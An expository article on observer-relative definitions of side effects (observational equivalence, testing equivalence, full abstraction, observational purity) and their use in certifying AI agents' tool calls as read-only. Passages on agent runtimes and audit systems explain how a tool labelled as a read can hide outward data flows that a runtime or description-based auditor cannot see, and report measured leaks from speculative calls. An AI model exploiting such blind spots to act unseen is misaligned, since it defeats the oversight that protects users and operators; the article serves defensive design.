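# Side-effect freedom relative to an observer: observational purity, noninterference and the certification of AI agents' tool calls

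## Why "no side effect" needs an observer

In programming, a side effect is anything an operation does besides returning its result. Saving a file has a side effect, while adding two numbers has none in the usual sense. Programmers care about the difference because they can run an operation that has no side effects early, twice or not at all without affecting the rest of the program. But every operation on a real computer takes time and heats a chip, so a programmer who calls an operation free of side effects means that it has none that matter to some observer, and usually doesn't say who that observer is. Research on programming languages and computer security has produced several exact ways to specify the observer, which people who build AI agents now need too.

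An AI agent is a language model with software around it. According to *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), in current engineering usage this software holds the model's instructions and a set of tools, which are functions the model can invoke, and feeds each result back to the model until the model produces a final answer. A tool call is a request to run one tool with given arguments. The runtime is the software that carries out an agent's tool calls and decides which to run, delay, repeat or refuse. Deciding is easier when the runtime knows that a call has no side effects. For instance, it may skip asking the user for permission. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common interface between agents and tools, suggests this as one use for its read-only label.

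Definitions in this field tend to leave out the observer. Law and colleagues say a tool has side effects if it alters "some external state". *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which sorts tools by their effects, defines a READ tool as one that looks at the state without changing it. Either definition is enough to classify a tool that adds two numbers or one that deletes a file, but a customer lookup is harder to classify.

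### A lookup with five effects

Take a tool get_customer(id), which returns the name and address of one customer. Most developers would list it as a read. Each call also does the following:

- (a) it stores the record in a private cache, so that a later call for the same customer can skip the database;
- (b) it updates a "last viewed" date that colleagues can see on the customer's page;
- (c) it adds a line to the service's access log;
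- (d) it uses one of 100 hourly requests that several users share;
- (e) it sends the address to an outside mapping service.

All of these have ordinary counterparts. *Allowing State Changes in Specifications* (Barnett, Naumann and colleagues, 2006) uses an internal cache as its standard example of a side effect that callers cannot observe, and adds a log file that the rest of the program never reads. For (b), Salesforce's *Mark Records as Recently Viewed* describes an ordinary query to the company's customer database that, with the words FOR VIEW added, also marks the record it fetches as viewed. Salesforce's reference page *FOR VIEW* warns developers to add those words only if the logged-in user will definitely view the record, because otherwise the update is false. An agent that works through a few hundred customers overnight could easily produce false viewing dates.

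Shared quotas are also common. GitHub allows 1,000 requests an hour per repository for one kind of access token, according to *Rate limits for the REST API*. An earlier version of GitHub's documentation describes a limit of 5,000 an hour shared by all the applications a user has authorised, so one application could use up another's allowance. As for (e), *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists sending data to another service among the effects that a tool's interface does not show. A tool can start sending data to a new recipient without any change to its interface.

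A colleague who watches the customer's page notices (b) and knows nothing of (e). The mapping company has the opposite experience.

### Observers as functions

The state of the modelled system is everything stored in it at one moment, which here means the customer records, the cache, the log and the request counter. A trace is the ordered record of events in one run, including messages that leave the system. An observer is a function O that takes a state or a trace and returns a view, which is what that observer sees of it. The colleague's function returns only the date on the page. The mapping company's function takes a trace and returns the messages addressed to that company.

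Security researchers have long used this device. The machine model in *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (2013) includes a function that assigns an observation to each state and each party. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (2014) extends it to whole runs, where a party's view is the history of its observations and actions. The same stored fact can look different to two observers. In Salesforce, the last-viewed date is when the current user last opened the record, so two colleagues may see different dates for the same customer. An observer can also be a surrounding program that runs further code after the call and compares the outcomes.

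Write s·c for the state that results from making call c in state s, and s·c·β for the state after a further sequence β of calls, by anyone. The call c is side-effect-free for O when

O(s·c·β) = O(s·β), for every state s and every sequence β.

A call has no side effect for an observer if replacing it with doing nothing would leave everything the observer sees later unchanged. For an observer who sees traces, the comparison is between the traces of the runs with and without the call, instead of their states.

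The right-hand side describes a second run, and deleting the call from the first run's trace does not produce it. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for calls that an agent issues and then abandons. It points out that these calls affect the caches, retry counters and request limits that later calls encounter. Those effects would still show in the trace after the abandoned call was deleted from it.

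The later calls β are the same on both sides, regardless of what the agent would have chosen. Suppose the agent reads that a customer lives in Lyon and emails the Lyon office. The email is a separate tool call with its own effects. If it counted as an effect of the lookup, hardly any useful lookup would be side-effect free, since agents look things up in order to act on what they find.

Two extreme choices of O show how much the choice matters. If O returns the whole physical state of the machine, including its clock, memory and temperature, even adding two numbers fails the test, because the processor does some work. Barnett and colleagues avoid this by considering only effects that a program in Java or C# could detect, and they ignore memory use and power consumption. If O instead returns the same value for every state, the two sides of the equation always agree, so even a call that deletes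 the entire customer database is side-effect-free for that observer.

### Stronger and weaker observers

Between the extremes, some observers see everything that certain others see. Suppose O1's view can be computed from O2's, so that there is a function p with O1(s) = p(O2(s)) in every state. If c is side-effect-free for O2, then

O1(s·c·β) = p(O2(s·c·β)) = p(O2(s·β)) = O1(s·β),

and c is side-effect-free for O1 as well. Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2022), in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information*, trace this way of ranking views to a little-read note of 1953 by Claude Shannon. Such a p exists exactly when O2 tells apart every pair of states that O1 tells apart. The observer of the whole state is at the top of the ranking and the blank observer at the bottom.

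The converse fails, as the request quota shows. Suppose users have used 40 of the 100 requests, so the counter is at 60. O2 reads the counter. O1 sees only a status light, which is green while any requests remain and red at zero, so anyone who can read the counter can work out what the light shows. One call to get_customer lowers the counter to 59, and then other people make their own requests in the same hour.

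| Later requests attempted | Counter without the call | Counter with the call | Light without the call | Light with the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 59 | green | green |
| 58 | 2 | 1 | green | green |
| 59 | 1 | 0 | green | red |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | red | red |

If the others make at most 58 requests before the hour ends, the call is side-effect-free, as far as the quota goes, for the person watching the light but not for the person reading the counter. After their 59th request, the light also differs between the runs with and without the call. After their 60th, both counters read zero, but in the run with the call the service has refused one of their requests.

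The limit of 58 is therefore part of the claim. Without a limit, only a view that reveals nothing about the counter would pass. A view that is the same at 60 and 59 must also be the same at 59 and 58, because one further request turns the first pair into the second, and so on down to zero. In *Observer-Quotient Security*, Alpay and Sarıoğlu (2026) make the general point for cryptography that a security statement has to fix its observers, its adversaries and its time horizon, and that a proof about one step may not cover later ones. An observer who can read the counter is realistic, since GitHub lets users query their remaining allowance without counting the query against it.

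The ranking is only partial. Nobody can compute the colleague's view from the mapping company's, or the reverse, so a guarantee for one doesn't cover the other. In a deterministic system, separate guarantees for each also cover the two together, since a pair of views can differ only if at least one of them differs. With randomness, this can fail. For example, the colleague and the mapping company might each receive a random bit, with the two bits independent without the call and identical with it. Each party alone sees a fair coin in both cases, but by comparing bits over several runs they can detect the call.

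### Change, visibility and harm

It is easy to run together whether get_customer changed anything, whether anyone can see the change, and whether the change does harm.

A list of what belongs to the state is enough to decide whether a call changes it, without reference to an observer. By that test the tool is not read-only, because (a) to (d) all alter something stored. Alpay and Sarıoğlu use the term "hidden continuation" for a step that changes the state while every listed observer sees the same as before. Writing to the cache is a hidden continuation for a caller who sees only returned records, provided that the cached record stays equal to the one in the database. If the customer moves and the tool keeps returning the old address, that caller can detect the cache. A caller who can time the lookups may notice it sooner, because the second lookup is faster.

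A call can also have a visible effect without changing the system under study. Effect (e) may leave the company's own data untouched, but it gives the mapping company an address. Mohammadi and colleagues measured how much such disclosures reveal when an agent makes speculative calls, which are calls made before it has decided that it needs the result. In their motivating example, a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early, and the agent searches for tenant law but also, on a guess, for free apartments and personal loan rates. The outside services keep those extra queries even though the answer never uses their results.

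In the main test, on 30 hand-built tasks, a language model read what the services had received and tried to pick each task's sensitive topic from 30 candidates. It succeeded 44% of the time when the agent made only the calls it needed and 97% when the agent also speculated, even if speculation was restricted to read-only tools. When a live model planned the calls, the attacker succeeded 34% of the time without speculation and 49% with it, so the size of the leak depends heavily on the set-up. The read-only restriction again made no difference. The attacker's success also depended heavily on what it could see. Across all the policies tested, it succeeded 26% of the time with the services' records, 24% with the runtime's log, and 4%, about what guessing would give, with only network addresses, message sizes and timing. The network result might not carry over to services whose addresses reveal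 the topic.

The runtime is also an observer, and often a weak one. *Cordon* (2026), a design for controlling agents' side effects, points out that an enforcement mechanism cannot reliably decide whether to allow an effect if a forbidden history and a permitted one look the same to it. A runtime that sees only the request and the returned record cannot distinguish get_customer from a version that never contacts the mapping company.

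Whether an effect is harmful is a separate question from whether someone can observe it. The company, for example, wants the line in the access log and wants auditors to see it. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) uses tool descriptions to sort 69 agent tools into 44 local reads, 24 writes or outward actions, and one external read, a web-page fetcher whose address field can carry data out. Local reads skip the audit, on the grounds that a read planted by an attacker does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something, and those later steps are still checked. This argument about harm is reasonable, but it relies on the descriptions. Effect (e) puts get_customer in the same class as the web-page fetcher, but a description that mentioned only the customer record would put it among the local reads.

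*PrivacyFlow* (2026), a test of whether agents leak private data, defines its observer more explicitly. It never counts calls to read-only tools as leaks, and it treats notes that the agent writes for the user as visible only to the user, on the stated assumption that an outside adversary has no side channel into the user's environment. Harm can also occur where nobody sees a change. Alpay and Sarıoğlu mention an industrial plant that an attacker pushes off course while every sensor reading stays normal.

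Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines side effects and harm separately. An action has a side effect if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the likely state of components named in an insurance contract, such as ledgers or production systems, and the agent cannot freely and instantly undo the change. The action's price is the risk of eventual loss if the agent takes it, minus the risk if the agent takes a safe default instead, such as saving a draft rather than sending an email. Chen calculates both risks with the same policy, the agent's rule for choosing what to do next, but lets the later calls differ. A lookup that no observer could detect might therefore still have a high price if what the agent reads leads it to do damage.

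## Observational equivalence: when no surrounding program can tell two pieces of code apart

A surrounding program can be a more searching observer than a person watching a status light. It can call a piece of code several times, give it odd arguments or run it inside an error handler, and then base its own result on what happened. Programming-language researchers call such a program a context and write it C[−], where the dash marks a hole. Putting a piece of code M into the hole gives a complete program, C[M]. Two pieces of code M and N are observationally equivalent when

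C[M] and C[N] give the same observable outcome, for every permitted context C.

Many researchers call observational equivalence "contextual equivalence". For example, if two implementations of a stack are equivalent, a programmer can use either in any program and get the same result (*An Introduction to Logical Relations*, 2019).

According to *Applicative Bisimulation and Quantum λ-Calculi (Long Version)* (2015), observational equivalence goes back to Morris's *Lambda Calculus Models of Programming Languages* (1968). Morris studied the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which every value is a function. He treated two expressions as equivalent if replacing one with the other inside a larger expression never changed whether the larger expression had a final answer, or what that answer was. Plotkin (1977) applied the idea to PCF, a small language with numbers, truth values and recursive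 functions. In PCF, only expressions that produce a number or a truth value count as programs, and other expressions matter only as parts of programs.

The definition of a side-effect-free call in the previous section is a special case of observational equivalence, where M is the call with its result thrown away and N does nothing. Each permitted context brings the system into some state s, runs the code in the hole and then the later calls β, and reports the observer's view.

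### What counts as an outcome, and which contexts count

Some definitions of equivalence depend only on whether programs terminate. In *Bialgebraic Reasoning on Higher-Order Program Equivalence* (2024), two programs are equivalent if, in every context, either both terminate or neither does. This definition still distinguishes programs by their answers. Code returning 3 is not equivalent to code returning 4, because one of the contexts terminates if the answer is 3 and loops forever otherwise.

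That trick fails in a language where every program ends. *Graph IRs for Impure Higher-Order Languages (Technical Report)* (2023) uses such a language, so it compares true-or-false answers instead. If the answers were functions, the definition would be circular, because comparing them requires already knowing when two functions are equivalent.

Programs can also get stuck, meaning they stop without an answer because no rule covers the next step. *Applicative Bisimulations for Delimited-Control Operators* (2012) gives two definitions of equivalence for a language where this happens. Under the first, a stuck program can be equivalent to one that loops forever. The paper adopts the second, which distinguishes them. The second definition would also suit an agent waiting for a tool's reply, because an error message gives the agent more information than silence does.

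The choice of contexts matters just as much, because once the outcomes are fixed, allowing more contexts makes equivalence harder to achieve. An agent with a command line on the server is a much stronger context than one that can only call get_customer, since it may be able to open the tool's cache files.

A proof that two pieces of code are equivalent has to cover infinitely many contexts, although a single context is enough to show that they differ. *Bialgebraic Reasoning on Higher-Order Program Equivalence* describes logical relations as the most widely used way to avoid checking every context. The method relates two functions if they turn related arguments into related results. Once researchers have proved for a whole language that related code is observationally equivalent, they can check individual pairs without going through the contexts.

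### One call or two

Felleisen, in *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages* (1991), gives a pair of programs that bears directly on tool calls. In simplified notation:

```
M:   return f(0)
N:   f(0); return f(0)
```

N calls f, discards the result and calls f again. In a purely functional language, where nothing can change the value of a variable, M and N are equivalent. If f(0) never finishes, neither program does. If it returns a value v, the second call in N also returns v, so both programs return v.

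Now add assignment, which lets a program give a variable a new value, and consider this context:

```
f := function(x) { f := loop_forever; return 0 };
[ − ]
```

The first call to f returns 0 and replaces f with a function that never finishes. M calls f once and returns 0, while N calls it a second time and runs forever. The text of M and N hasn't changed, but the language now has a context that can tell them apart. A shared request quota has much the same effect. With one request left in the hour, a program that looks up a customer once succeeds, but one that looks the customer up twice fails.

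Adding other features to the language breaks other equivalences. Felleisen compares a function that loops forever with one that calls f(0) before looping forever. Functional contexts can't separate them, because neither ever returns. Adding an abort command lets a context supply an f that stops the whole program and returns 0, so the program containing the second function ends while the other still loops. A context with a clock could separate even M and N in the functional language, since two calls usually take longer than one.

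### Why new features break old equivalences

Felleisen wanted to compare the power of languages. Most languages can compute the same functions, so he asked whether programmers could obtain a new feature by rewriting it locally. For example, a language with "while" but no "repeat" can replace every "repeat s until e" with "s; while not e do s". This rewriting uses one fixed template, leaves the rest of the program alone and never changes whether the program ends. When such a template exists, the old language can *macro-express* the feature.

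Felleisen proved that if a new feature separates two pieces of old code that used to be equivalent, the old language cannot macro-express that feature. Suppose M and N are equivalent in the old language, a context C using the new feature separates them, and a template for the feature exists. M and N do not use the feature, so applying the template to C[M] and C[N] changes only C, giving D[M] and D[N] for a single old-language context D. The rewriting preserves whether a program ends, so D also separates M from N, which contradicts their equivalence in the old language.

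Assignment lets a program tell one call from two, so no template can replace it. Felleisen illustrates the difference in practice with a procedure that counts the transactions it handles. With assignment, the procedure keeps the count in a private variable. In a functional language, callers typically have to pass in the current count and take back the new one, so the counting is visible in the procedure's interface. Hiding the count is convenient for programmers, but it means an interface may no longer show everything a call does.

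The theorem suggests, as a rule of thumb, that giving an agent a new tool should preserve earlier equivalences if the tool only bundles existing calls in a fixed way, because a context could have made those calls itself. A tool that reads the request counter may break some of those equivalences, so anyone relying on the old proofs would have to check them again.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a feature can add expressive power without making any two previously equivalent pieces of code distinguishable. Felleisen considers a language with call/cc, a command that saves the current point in a program so the program can jump back to it later. This language cannot express abort, yet adding abort breaks none of its equivalences.

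### Differences that surface later

Two pieces of code can differ even if an observer sees the same thing at the end of a single run of each from the same state. For example, the status light for the request quota looks the same just after get_customer runs as it would without the call, but it may differ many requests later. By this test, the call could be deleted, but a longer program would then behave differently.

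The remedy is to require a congruence, an equivalence that still holds when both sides are placed in the same context. If M and N are related, then so are D[M] and D[N], for every context D. A programmer or compiler can then replace one part of a large program without re-examining the rest.

Observational equivalence is a congruence almost by construction, as *Applicative Bisimulation and Quantum λ-Calculi (Long Version)* remarks. If M and N are equivalent, then so are D[M] and D[N] for any context D, because placing these in a further context C is the same as placing M and N in the single context C[D[−]], where their outcomes agree.

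This argument works only if nesting one permitted context inside another always gives a permitted context. The guarantee for the status light, which held for up to 58 later requests, fails this condition. Two contexts that make 40 requests each are within the limit, but nesting one inside the other brings the total to 80. A certificate with such a limit can still be useful, but whoever combines certified parts has to add up the requests.

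Observational equivalence is also the most permissive congruence that never relates two complete programs with different outcomes. If any such congruence relates M and N, it also relates C[M] and C[N] for every C, so their outcomes agree and M and N are observationally equivalent. *The λ Insight Formally and the Science of Syntax*, a short evaluation of Morris's thesis, calls the definition, together with a proof of this kind, the thesis's most important and lasting contribution.

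In *Observational Purity and Encapsulation* (2005), Naumann considers when a check inside a program is equivalent to doing nothing. One natural test compares only the parts of the final state that code outside a module can read. Naumann notes that the resulting relation is not a congruence, and that it fails at procedure calls. It fails there because a procedure inside the module may read a hidden field and return something that depends on it.

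Naumann also excludes contexts that can do arithmetic on memory addresses. Even a check that only creates a temporary object may change where the next object goes in memory, and such a context could detect the difference.

### Three vending machines

Each program so far has had one outcome in each context. But many services run indefinitely, and their behaviour may depend on timing or chance, so a single final value describes them poorly. Felleisen acknowledges that his definition, which is based only on termination, needs adjusting for programs with endless output. For such systems, researchers compare the events that can occur and their order.

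Consider three vending machines. Each takes a coin, waits for the customer to press a button and then serves tea or coffee. A dot means "then" and a plus sign marks alternatives:

- Open = coin · button · (tea + coffee)
- Early = coin · button · tea + coin · button · coffee
- Late = coin · (button · tea + button · coffee)

Open unlocks two hatches after the customer presses the button, and the customer takes either drink. Early selects a drink when the coin drops, without showing which, and Late does so when the customer presses the button. Early and Late each unlock only the hatch for the selected drink.

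Two systems are trace equivalent if they can produce the same traces. All three machines can take a coin, then a button press, and then serve tea or coffee, so they are trace equivalent. A customer who wants tea would still prefer Open, because the other two may refuse it.

De Nicola and Hennessy's *Testing Equivalences for Processes* (1984) captured this difference by treating tests as observers. A test is a process that interacts with the system and may report success. A system *may* pass a test if at least one run succeeds, and it *must* pass if every run does. Comparing systems by the tests they may pass, by those they must pass, or by both gives three equivalences. Here "testing equivalence" means the one that uses both.

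Open must pass the test "insert a coin, press the button, take tea", whereas Early and Late may pass or fail it. According to *Fair Testing*, may-testing is based on traces, while must-testing also depends on what a system can refuse and whether it can run forever without responding. Early and Late agree on both counts. After the coin, each offers only the button, and after the button each may refuse either tea or coffee, but not both, so no test can reveal when the machine chose between them.

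Bisimulation distinguishes Early from Late. Two states are bisimilar if every step from either one can be matched by the same kind of step from the other, leading again to bisimilar states. Suppose Early takes a coin and moves to a state that can only serve tea. Late has to match this with its own coin step, which leaves both drinks possible. Late can then take the button step that leads to coffee. Early can match the button press only by moving to a state that serves tea, so it can't match Late's next step, serving coffee.

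| Pair | Trace equivalent | Testing equivalent | Bisimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and Early | yes | no | no |
| Open and Late | yes | no | no |
| Early and Late | yes | yes | no |

An experimenter could detect this last difference by copying the machine after the coin dropped. Pressing the button on many copies of Early would give the same drink every time, while copies of Late might give different ones. Ordinary customers can't copy a vending machine, but a runtime that saves and restores snapshots of a tool's environment can do something similar.

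For most users of a service, testing equivalence is more relevant than trace equivalence. Suppose a lookup sometimes leaves a customer record locked, so the next update may be refused. If refusals don't appear in the trace, the possible traces are the same with or without the lookup, and trace equivalence holds. Testing equivalence does not, because a colleague can no longer count on being able to update the record after the lookup.

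Bisimulation is stricter than most users need, but it is useful in proofs because bisimilar systems are also testing equivalent and the steps can be checked one at a time. *Testing Equivalence as a Bisimulation Equivalence* shows how to compute testing relations for finite systems with algorithms designed for bisimulation.

### When the attacker uses a different language

A proof that two pieces of code are equivalent covers only contexts written in the language it was proved for. Full abstraction means that two programs are equivalent under one description exactly when they are equivalent under another.

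Plotkin studied observational equivalence for mathematical models, which assign a meaning to each expression. A model is fully abstract if two expressions have the same meaning exactly when they are observationally equivalent. His counterexample to full abstraction uses two functions, M0 and M1, which take another function g and check that g(true, loop) and g(loop, true) return true and that g(false, false) returns false. Here "loop" is an argument whose evaluation never ends. If g passes, M0 returns 0 and M1 returns 1. Otherwise, neither returns its number.

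No g written in PCF can pass. If g evaluates one of its arguments first, it runs forever when that argument is "loop". If it evaluates neither, it gives the same answer every time and fails the last check. M0 and M1 are therefore equivalent in PCF. But Plotkin's model also contains a function that evaluates both arguments in parallel and passes, so M0 and M1 have different meanings in the model. Adding a limited parallel facility to the language made the model fully abstract. Robin Milner, in *Fully abstract models of typed λ-calculi* (1977), instead found a fully abstract model for the language without parallelism.

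The same question arises for compilers, which translate programs from a source language into a lower-level one. A compiler is fully abstract if two source programs are equivalent exactly when their compiled versions are. This matters for security because an attacker may write code directly in the lower-level language, where contexts can do things that the source language forbids.

In *Securing the .NET Programming Model*, Kennedy identified several failures of this kind in Microsoft's .NET system, which compiles the language C# into an Intermediate Language, or IL. One concerned overriding, where a specialised class replaces a method of a more general class. For example, a general class Log might have a method "write", which the specialised class CheckedLog replaces with a version that rejects passwords. In C#, outside code that receives a CheckedLog can use only the checking version. A programmer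 might therefore conclude that removing a second check, made when the log is printed, would leave the program equivalent. But code written in IL could call the original "write" on the same object and store a password, exposing the difference between the programs with and without the second check. Kennedy described fixes and reported that version 2.0 of the .NET Common Language Runtime had removed the most serious problems.

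Even true and false can cause trouble. Consider two ways to test whether truth values x and y are the same:

```
same1:   return x == y
same2:   return (x and y) or (not x and not y)
```

A caller written in IL can tell same1 and same2 apart, although they look interchangeable in ordinary C#. In .NET a truth value occupies a byte, and Microsoft's *not all true are created equal* quotes the specification's rule that any byte other than zero means true. The caller can therefore pass 1 for x and 2 for y. Both are true, so same2 returns true, but same1 compares the bytes and returns false. Microsoft's developers confirmed with a test program that two true values can be unequal.

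A compiler could close this gap by converting every incoming truth value to 0 or 1, which would add a little work to each call. Patrignani and Garg (2018), in *Robustly Safe Compilation*, object that full abstraction can make compiled code do a lot of extra work that is irrelevant to security. They propose instead that the compiler preserve safety properties (statements that particular bad events never happen) whatever low-level code surrounds the compiled program. An attacker might then tell same1 from same2, but could not use the difference to make a program do something its source code rules out.

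## Observational purity: hidden changes that callers cannot detect

Observational purity arose from a practical problem with program specifications, which describe what code should do. For example, a specification may list the conditions that must hold before and after a procedure runs. Several specification languages for Java and C# let programmers write these conditions as ordinary program expressions, so that a tool can check them while the program runs. In Java and C#, an object stores data in fields, and its class defines those fields and the object's procedures, called methods. The specification of a method that adds an item to a list might call the list's "contains" method to confirm that the item is there.

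If "contains" changes something, the program may behave differently when checking is switched on. A programmer who turns on checking to find a bug could make the bug disappear. Barnett and colleagues describe three ways languages and tools dealt with this in 2006. ESC/Java, a checking tool, banned method calls from specifications. The Java Modeling Language (JML) allowed only methods that a tool could prove pure. Eiffel programmers were advised to avoid methods with side effects in specifications, but the language did not enforce this.

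JML's solution excluded methods that specifications needed. *Extensions of the theory of observational purity and a practical design* (Cok and Leavens, 2008) gives the example of "equals", which every Java class inherits and programs use to decide whether two objects match. If JML's designers declare the general version pure, every class's own version must be pure too. But some versions change existing objects in ways their callers would not notice, such as by storing earlier results in a cache or computing part of an object only when it is needed.

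### Weak purity and the assert test

A method is weakly pure if it changes no object that existed before the call. It may create new ones. (Naumann calls this "strongly pure".) To state this exactly, let a heap h be a table that gives the contents of every existing object, and let dom h be the set of objects in it. Write E, h → v, k when evaluating the expression E in heap h gives the value v and leaves the heap k. Then E is weakly pure when, for every h, v and k,

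if E, h → v, k, then k agrees with h on every object in dom h.

Sălcianu and Rinard's *Purity and Side Effect Analysis for Java Programs* illustrates this with a method that adds up the x-coordinates of a list of points. The method creates an iterator, an object that keeps its place in the list, and moves it forward at each step. The method is weakly pure because it changes only the iterator, which did not exist before the call. A method that swaps the x and y coordinates of every point in the list is not weakly pure.

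Barnett and colleagues wanted to admit more methods than this, so they began with what a specification needs from a method. Their criterion is

assert Q ≅ skip.

The command "assert Q" evaluates the condition Q and lets the program continue if Q is true, while "skip" does nothing. The equivalence ≅ must be a congruence, and equivalent commands must satisfy the same specifications.

Requiring identical heaps would be too strict even for weakly pure conditions, because evaluating Q may leave discarded objects behind. Barnett and colleagues therefore ignore objects' addresses and any objects the program can no longer reach. Under this looser comparison, they prove that every weakly pure Q meets the criterion. Naumann points out that the proof also needs a limit on what specifications can express. A specification that counts every object in memory, including unreachable ones, can detect a weakly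 pure method.

### The cached function

The main example in the work of Barnett and colleagues is a class C that saves the results of a slow calculation:

```
class C
   private table t, initially empty
   f(x):
      if t has no entry for x, then t[x] := expensive(x)
      return t[x]
```

Suppose expensive(7) is 49. The first call to f(7) adds the entry 7 → 49 to a table that already existed, so f is not weakly pure. But its callers get 49 every time and cannot see the table.

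Ignoring private data is an obvious way to admit f, but it relies on a relation that is not a congruence, as the previous section noted. This relation, written h ~ k, holds when two heaps agree on everything that code outside C can see. A method would then be pure if the heap after the call always stands in this relation to the heap before it. The method f passes, and "assert f(7) = 49" leaves outsiders with the same view as "skip". Barnett and colleagues give two counterexamples showing that ~ is not a congruence.

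For the first, add a method leak() to the class, which returns the number of entries in the table, and compare these programs:

```
assert f(7) = 49;   y := leak()
skip;               y := leak()
```

If the table starts empty, y ends up as 1 in the first program and 0 in the second. The variable y belongs to the outside code, so the difference is now visible.

Banning methods like leak() is not enough, because the second counterexample uses only f. Suppose two heaps look the same from outside, but one has the correct table entry 7 → 49 and the other has a corrupted entry 7 → 50. The relation ~ ignores the table, so it treats these heaps as equivalent. But "y := f(7)" sets y to 49 in one heap and 50 in the other, so by this standard the command is not even equivalent to itself. The corrupted heap would never arise in practice, since f stores only correct results, but the definition of ~ does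 not exclude it.

### The repair: a relation that every method preserves

Requiring every method of C to give matching results in any two heaps related by ~ would restore congruence, but it would also stop the class from making any real use of its private data. Barnett and colleagues instead let the programmer choose a narrower relation to suit the class. For the cached function, let h R k mean that h ~ k and that every entry in both tables is correct, so t[x] = expensive(x) for each stored x. This condition on the table is an invariant, meaning that it stays true between calls.

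A relation R is a simulation for C if it is transitive, ignores addresses and unreachable objects, and meets two further conditions:

- **Same outside view:** if h R k, then code outside C cannot tell h from k.
- **Preservation:** if a method of C runs with the same arguments in two related heaps and finishes in both, it returns equivalent values and leaves related heaps.

The relation R chosen for the cached function passes. If one heap has an entry for 7 and the other does not, f(7) looks up 49 in the first and calculates and stores it in the second. Both calls return 49 and leave the tables correct. The corrupted heap does not affect the result because R does not relate it to anything. If the class includes leak(), preservation fails, because R relates an empty table to a table with one correct entry, and leak() returns 0 for the first and 1 for the second. No other R would work, because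 any suitable relation has to relate the heap before a call to f to the heap after it.

The final definition says that E is observationally pure outside C when some simulation R for C satisfies

if E, h → v, k, then k R h,

for every v, k and properly initialised heap h. Under this definition, code in any other class can replace "assert Q" with "skip", wherever the assertion occurs, without a visible difference. Evaluating Q leaves a heap related to the one that "skip" leaves. Preservation keeps the two heaps related through all the code that follows, and related heaps look the same from outside.

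The same definition covers hidden changes other than caching. For example, a class stores a collection of items in an array with gaps, and some methods close the gaps as they work. A suitable R relates two arrays if they differ only in their gaps.

Observational purity depends on the whole class, as Naumann stresses, whereas weak purity depends only on the method and the code it calls. A programmer who later adds leak() to the class makes f observationally impure without changing f's code.

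### What the proof assumes

Even if the table is marked private, a method could return a reference to it, and outside code could then read or overwrite its entries. The theorem therefore relies on rules about which objects may hold references to which others. Verification researchers have devised several sets of such rules, which restrict programmers or require extra annotations in the code.

The proof also covers only sequential programs. Naumann conjectures that extending the theory to concurrent programs is straightforward, but does not do so. This matters for a tool that several agents use at once, because one call could find the cache half-updated by another.

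Cok and Leavens identify another gap. In the earlier theory, a program has no outcome once an assertion fails, and the equivalence compares only runs that have outcomes. The equivalence would therefore miss a side effect of one check that made a later check fail. This case can arise in practice because a failed assertion in JML's runtime checker raises an error, which the program can catch and then continue.

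### Proving that a method is observationally pure

Applying the definition directly means finding R and proving that every method preserves it. Naumann reduces this to the more familiar task of showing that two implementations are equivalent. If a simulation relates the original method to a weakly pure one that finishes whenever the original does, assertions can safely use the original.

Naumann's example is a method that multiplies a stored number by n and caches the last n and the product. Its weakly pure counterpart recomputes the product on every call. Another method in the class changes the stored number and also clears the cached product. Without that clearing step, the caching method could return an out-of-date product, and the proof of equivalence would fail.

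Without the condition about finishing, one could use a method that loops forever to "prove" any method pure. Such a method changes nothing, and it counts as equivalent to every other method because the theory compares only completed runs. Naumann leaves open whether every observationally pure method has a weakly pure counterpart.

Barnett and colleagues propose checking purity with information-flow analysis, which traces whether secret data can affect public results. They treat the table as secret and have the programmer prove that the returned entry equals expensive(x), which does not depend on the table. They did not extend the approach to methods that call themselves.

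*Checking Observational Purity of Procedures* (Arora, Komondoor and Ramalingam, 2019) does handle such methods. One example is a procedure that computes the factorial of n by calling itself on n − 1, and stores its latest argument as lastN and its latest result as g. When g is −1, nothing is stored. A conventional proof would require someone to state that the procedure computes factorials, and a theorem prover would then have to reason about factorials.

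Arora and colleagues avoid both steps by writing F for whatever function the procedure computes, and replacing the inner call with F(n − 1). They then use F in the invariant:

g = −1, or g = lastN × F(lastN − 1).

For n above 1, the procedure either calculates n × F(n − 1) or returns the stored g. It returns g only when lastN equals n, and the invariant guarantees that g is then also n × F(n − 1). Both routes give the same expression, so the proof doesn't depend on F being the factorial. Writing F presupposes that the procedure is pure, but the paper shows that the method is sound despite this apparent circularity by proving purity and the invariant together, by induction.

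Their tool uses a theorem prover to look for two runs that have the same argument but different results, or for a run that breaks the invariant. If neither exists, the procedure is pure. If the prover finds one, the procedure may still be pure, because the invariant may have been too weak. Given handwritten invariants, the tool approved five pure procedures in less than a second each and rejected several simple impure ones. A more direct approach, in which the prover had to find F itself, failed to scale even to simple examples. The authors present the experiment mainly as a sanity check, and it gives little evidence of how the tool would perform on large programs.

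Cok and Leavens designed a version of observational purity for everyday use in JML. Programmers mark hidden fields as "secret" and observationally pure methods as "query". A query method may change only its own group of secret fields, and its result must not depend on them. Each group belongs to a single object, so a method that compares two collections can compare their items without breaking the rules.

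The design requires planning, because a method declared weakly pure in a general class cannot become a query method in a more specialised one. Programmers would have to mark as "query" from the start nearly every method that a specification might use. Cok and Leavens reported an implementation in OpenJML, a set of tools for JML. But *Pure methods*, part of the OpenJML guide, lists four kinds of purity, all of which forbid any change to existing program state. Newer verifiers can be just as strict. For example, the verifier in *Expanding Specification Capabilities of a Gradual Verifier with Pure Functions* (2025) lets specifications call pure functions but not impure methods.

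### Automatic analysis and testing

Most automatic tools check weak purity, which does not require anyone to supply an invariant. Sălcianu and Rinard built a static analysis that works out, without running the code, which existing objects each method might change. They used it to verify that all the methods that check the internal consistency of eight data structures, including linked lists and hash tables, were weakly pure. This took three to nine seconds per structure.

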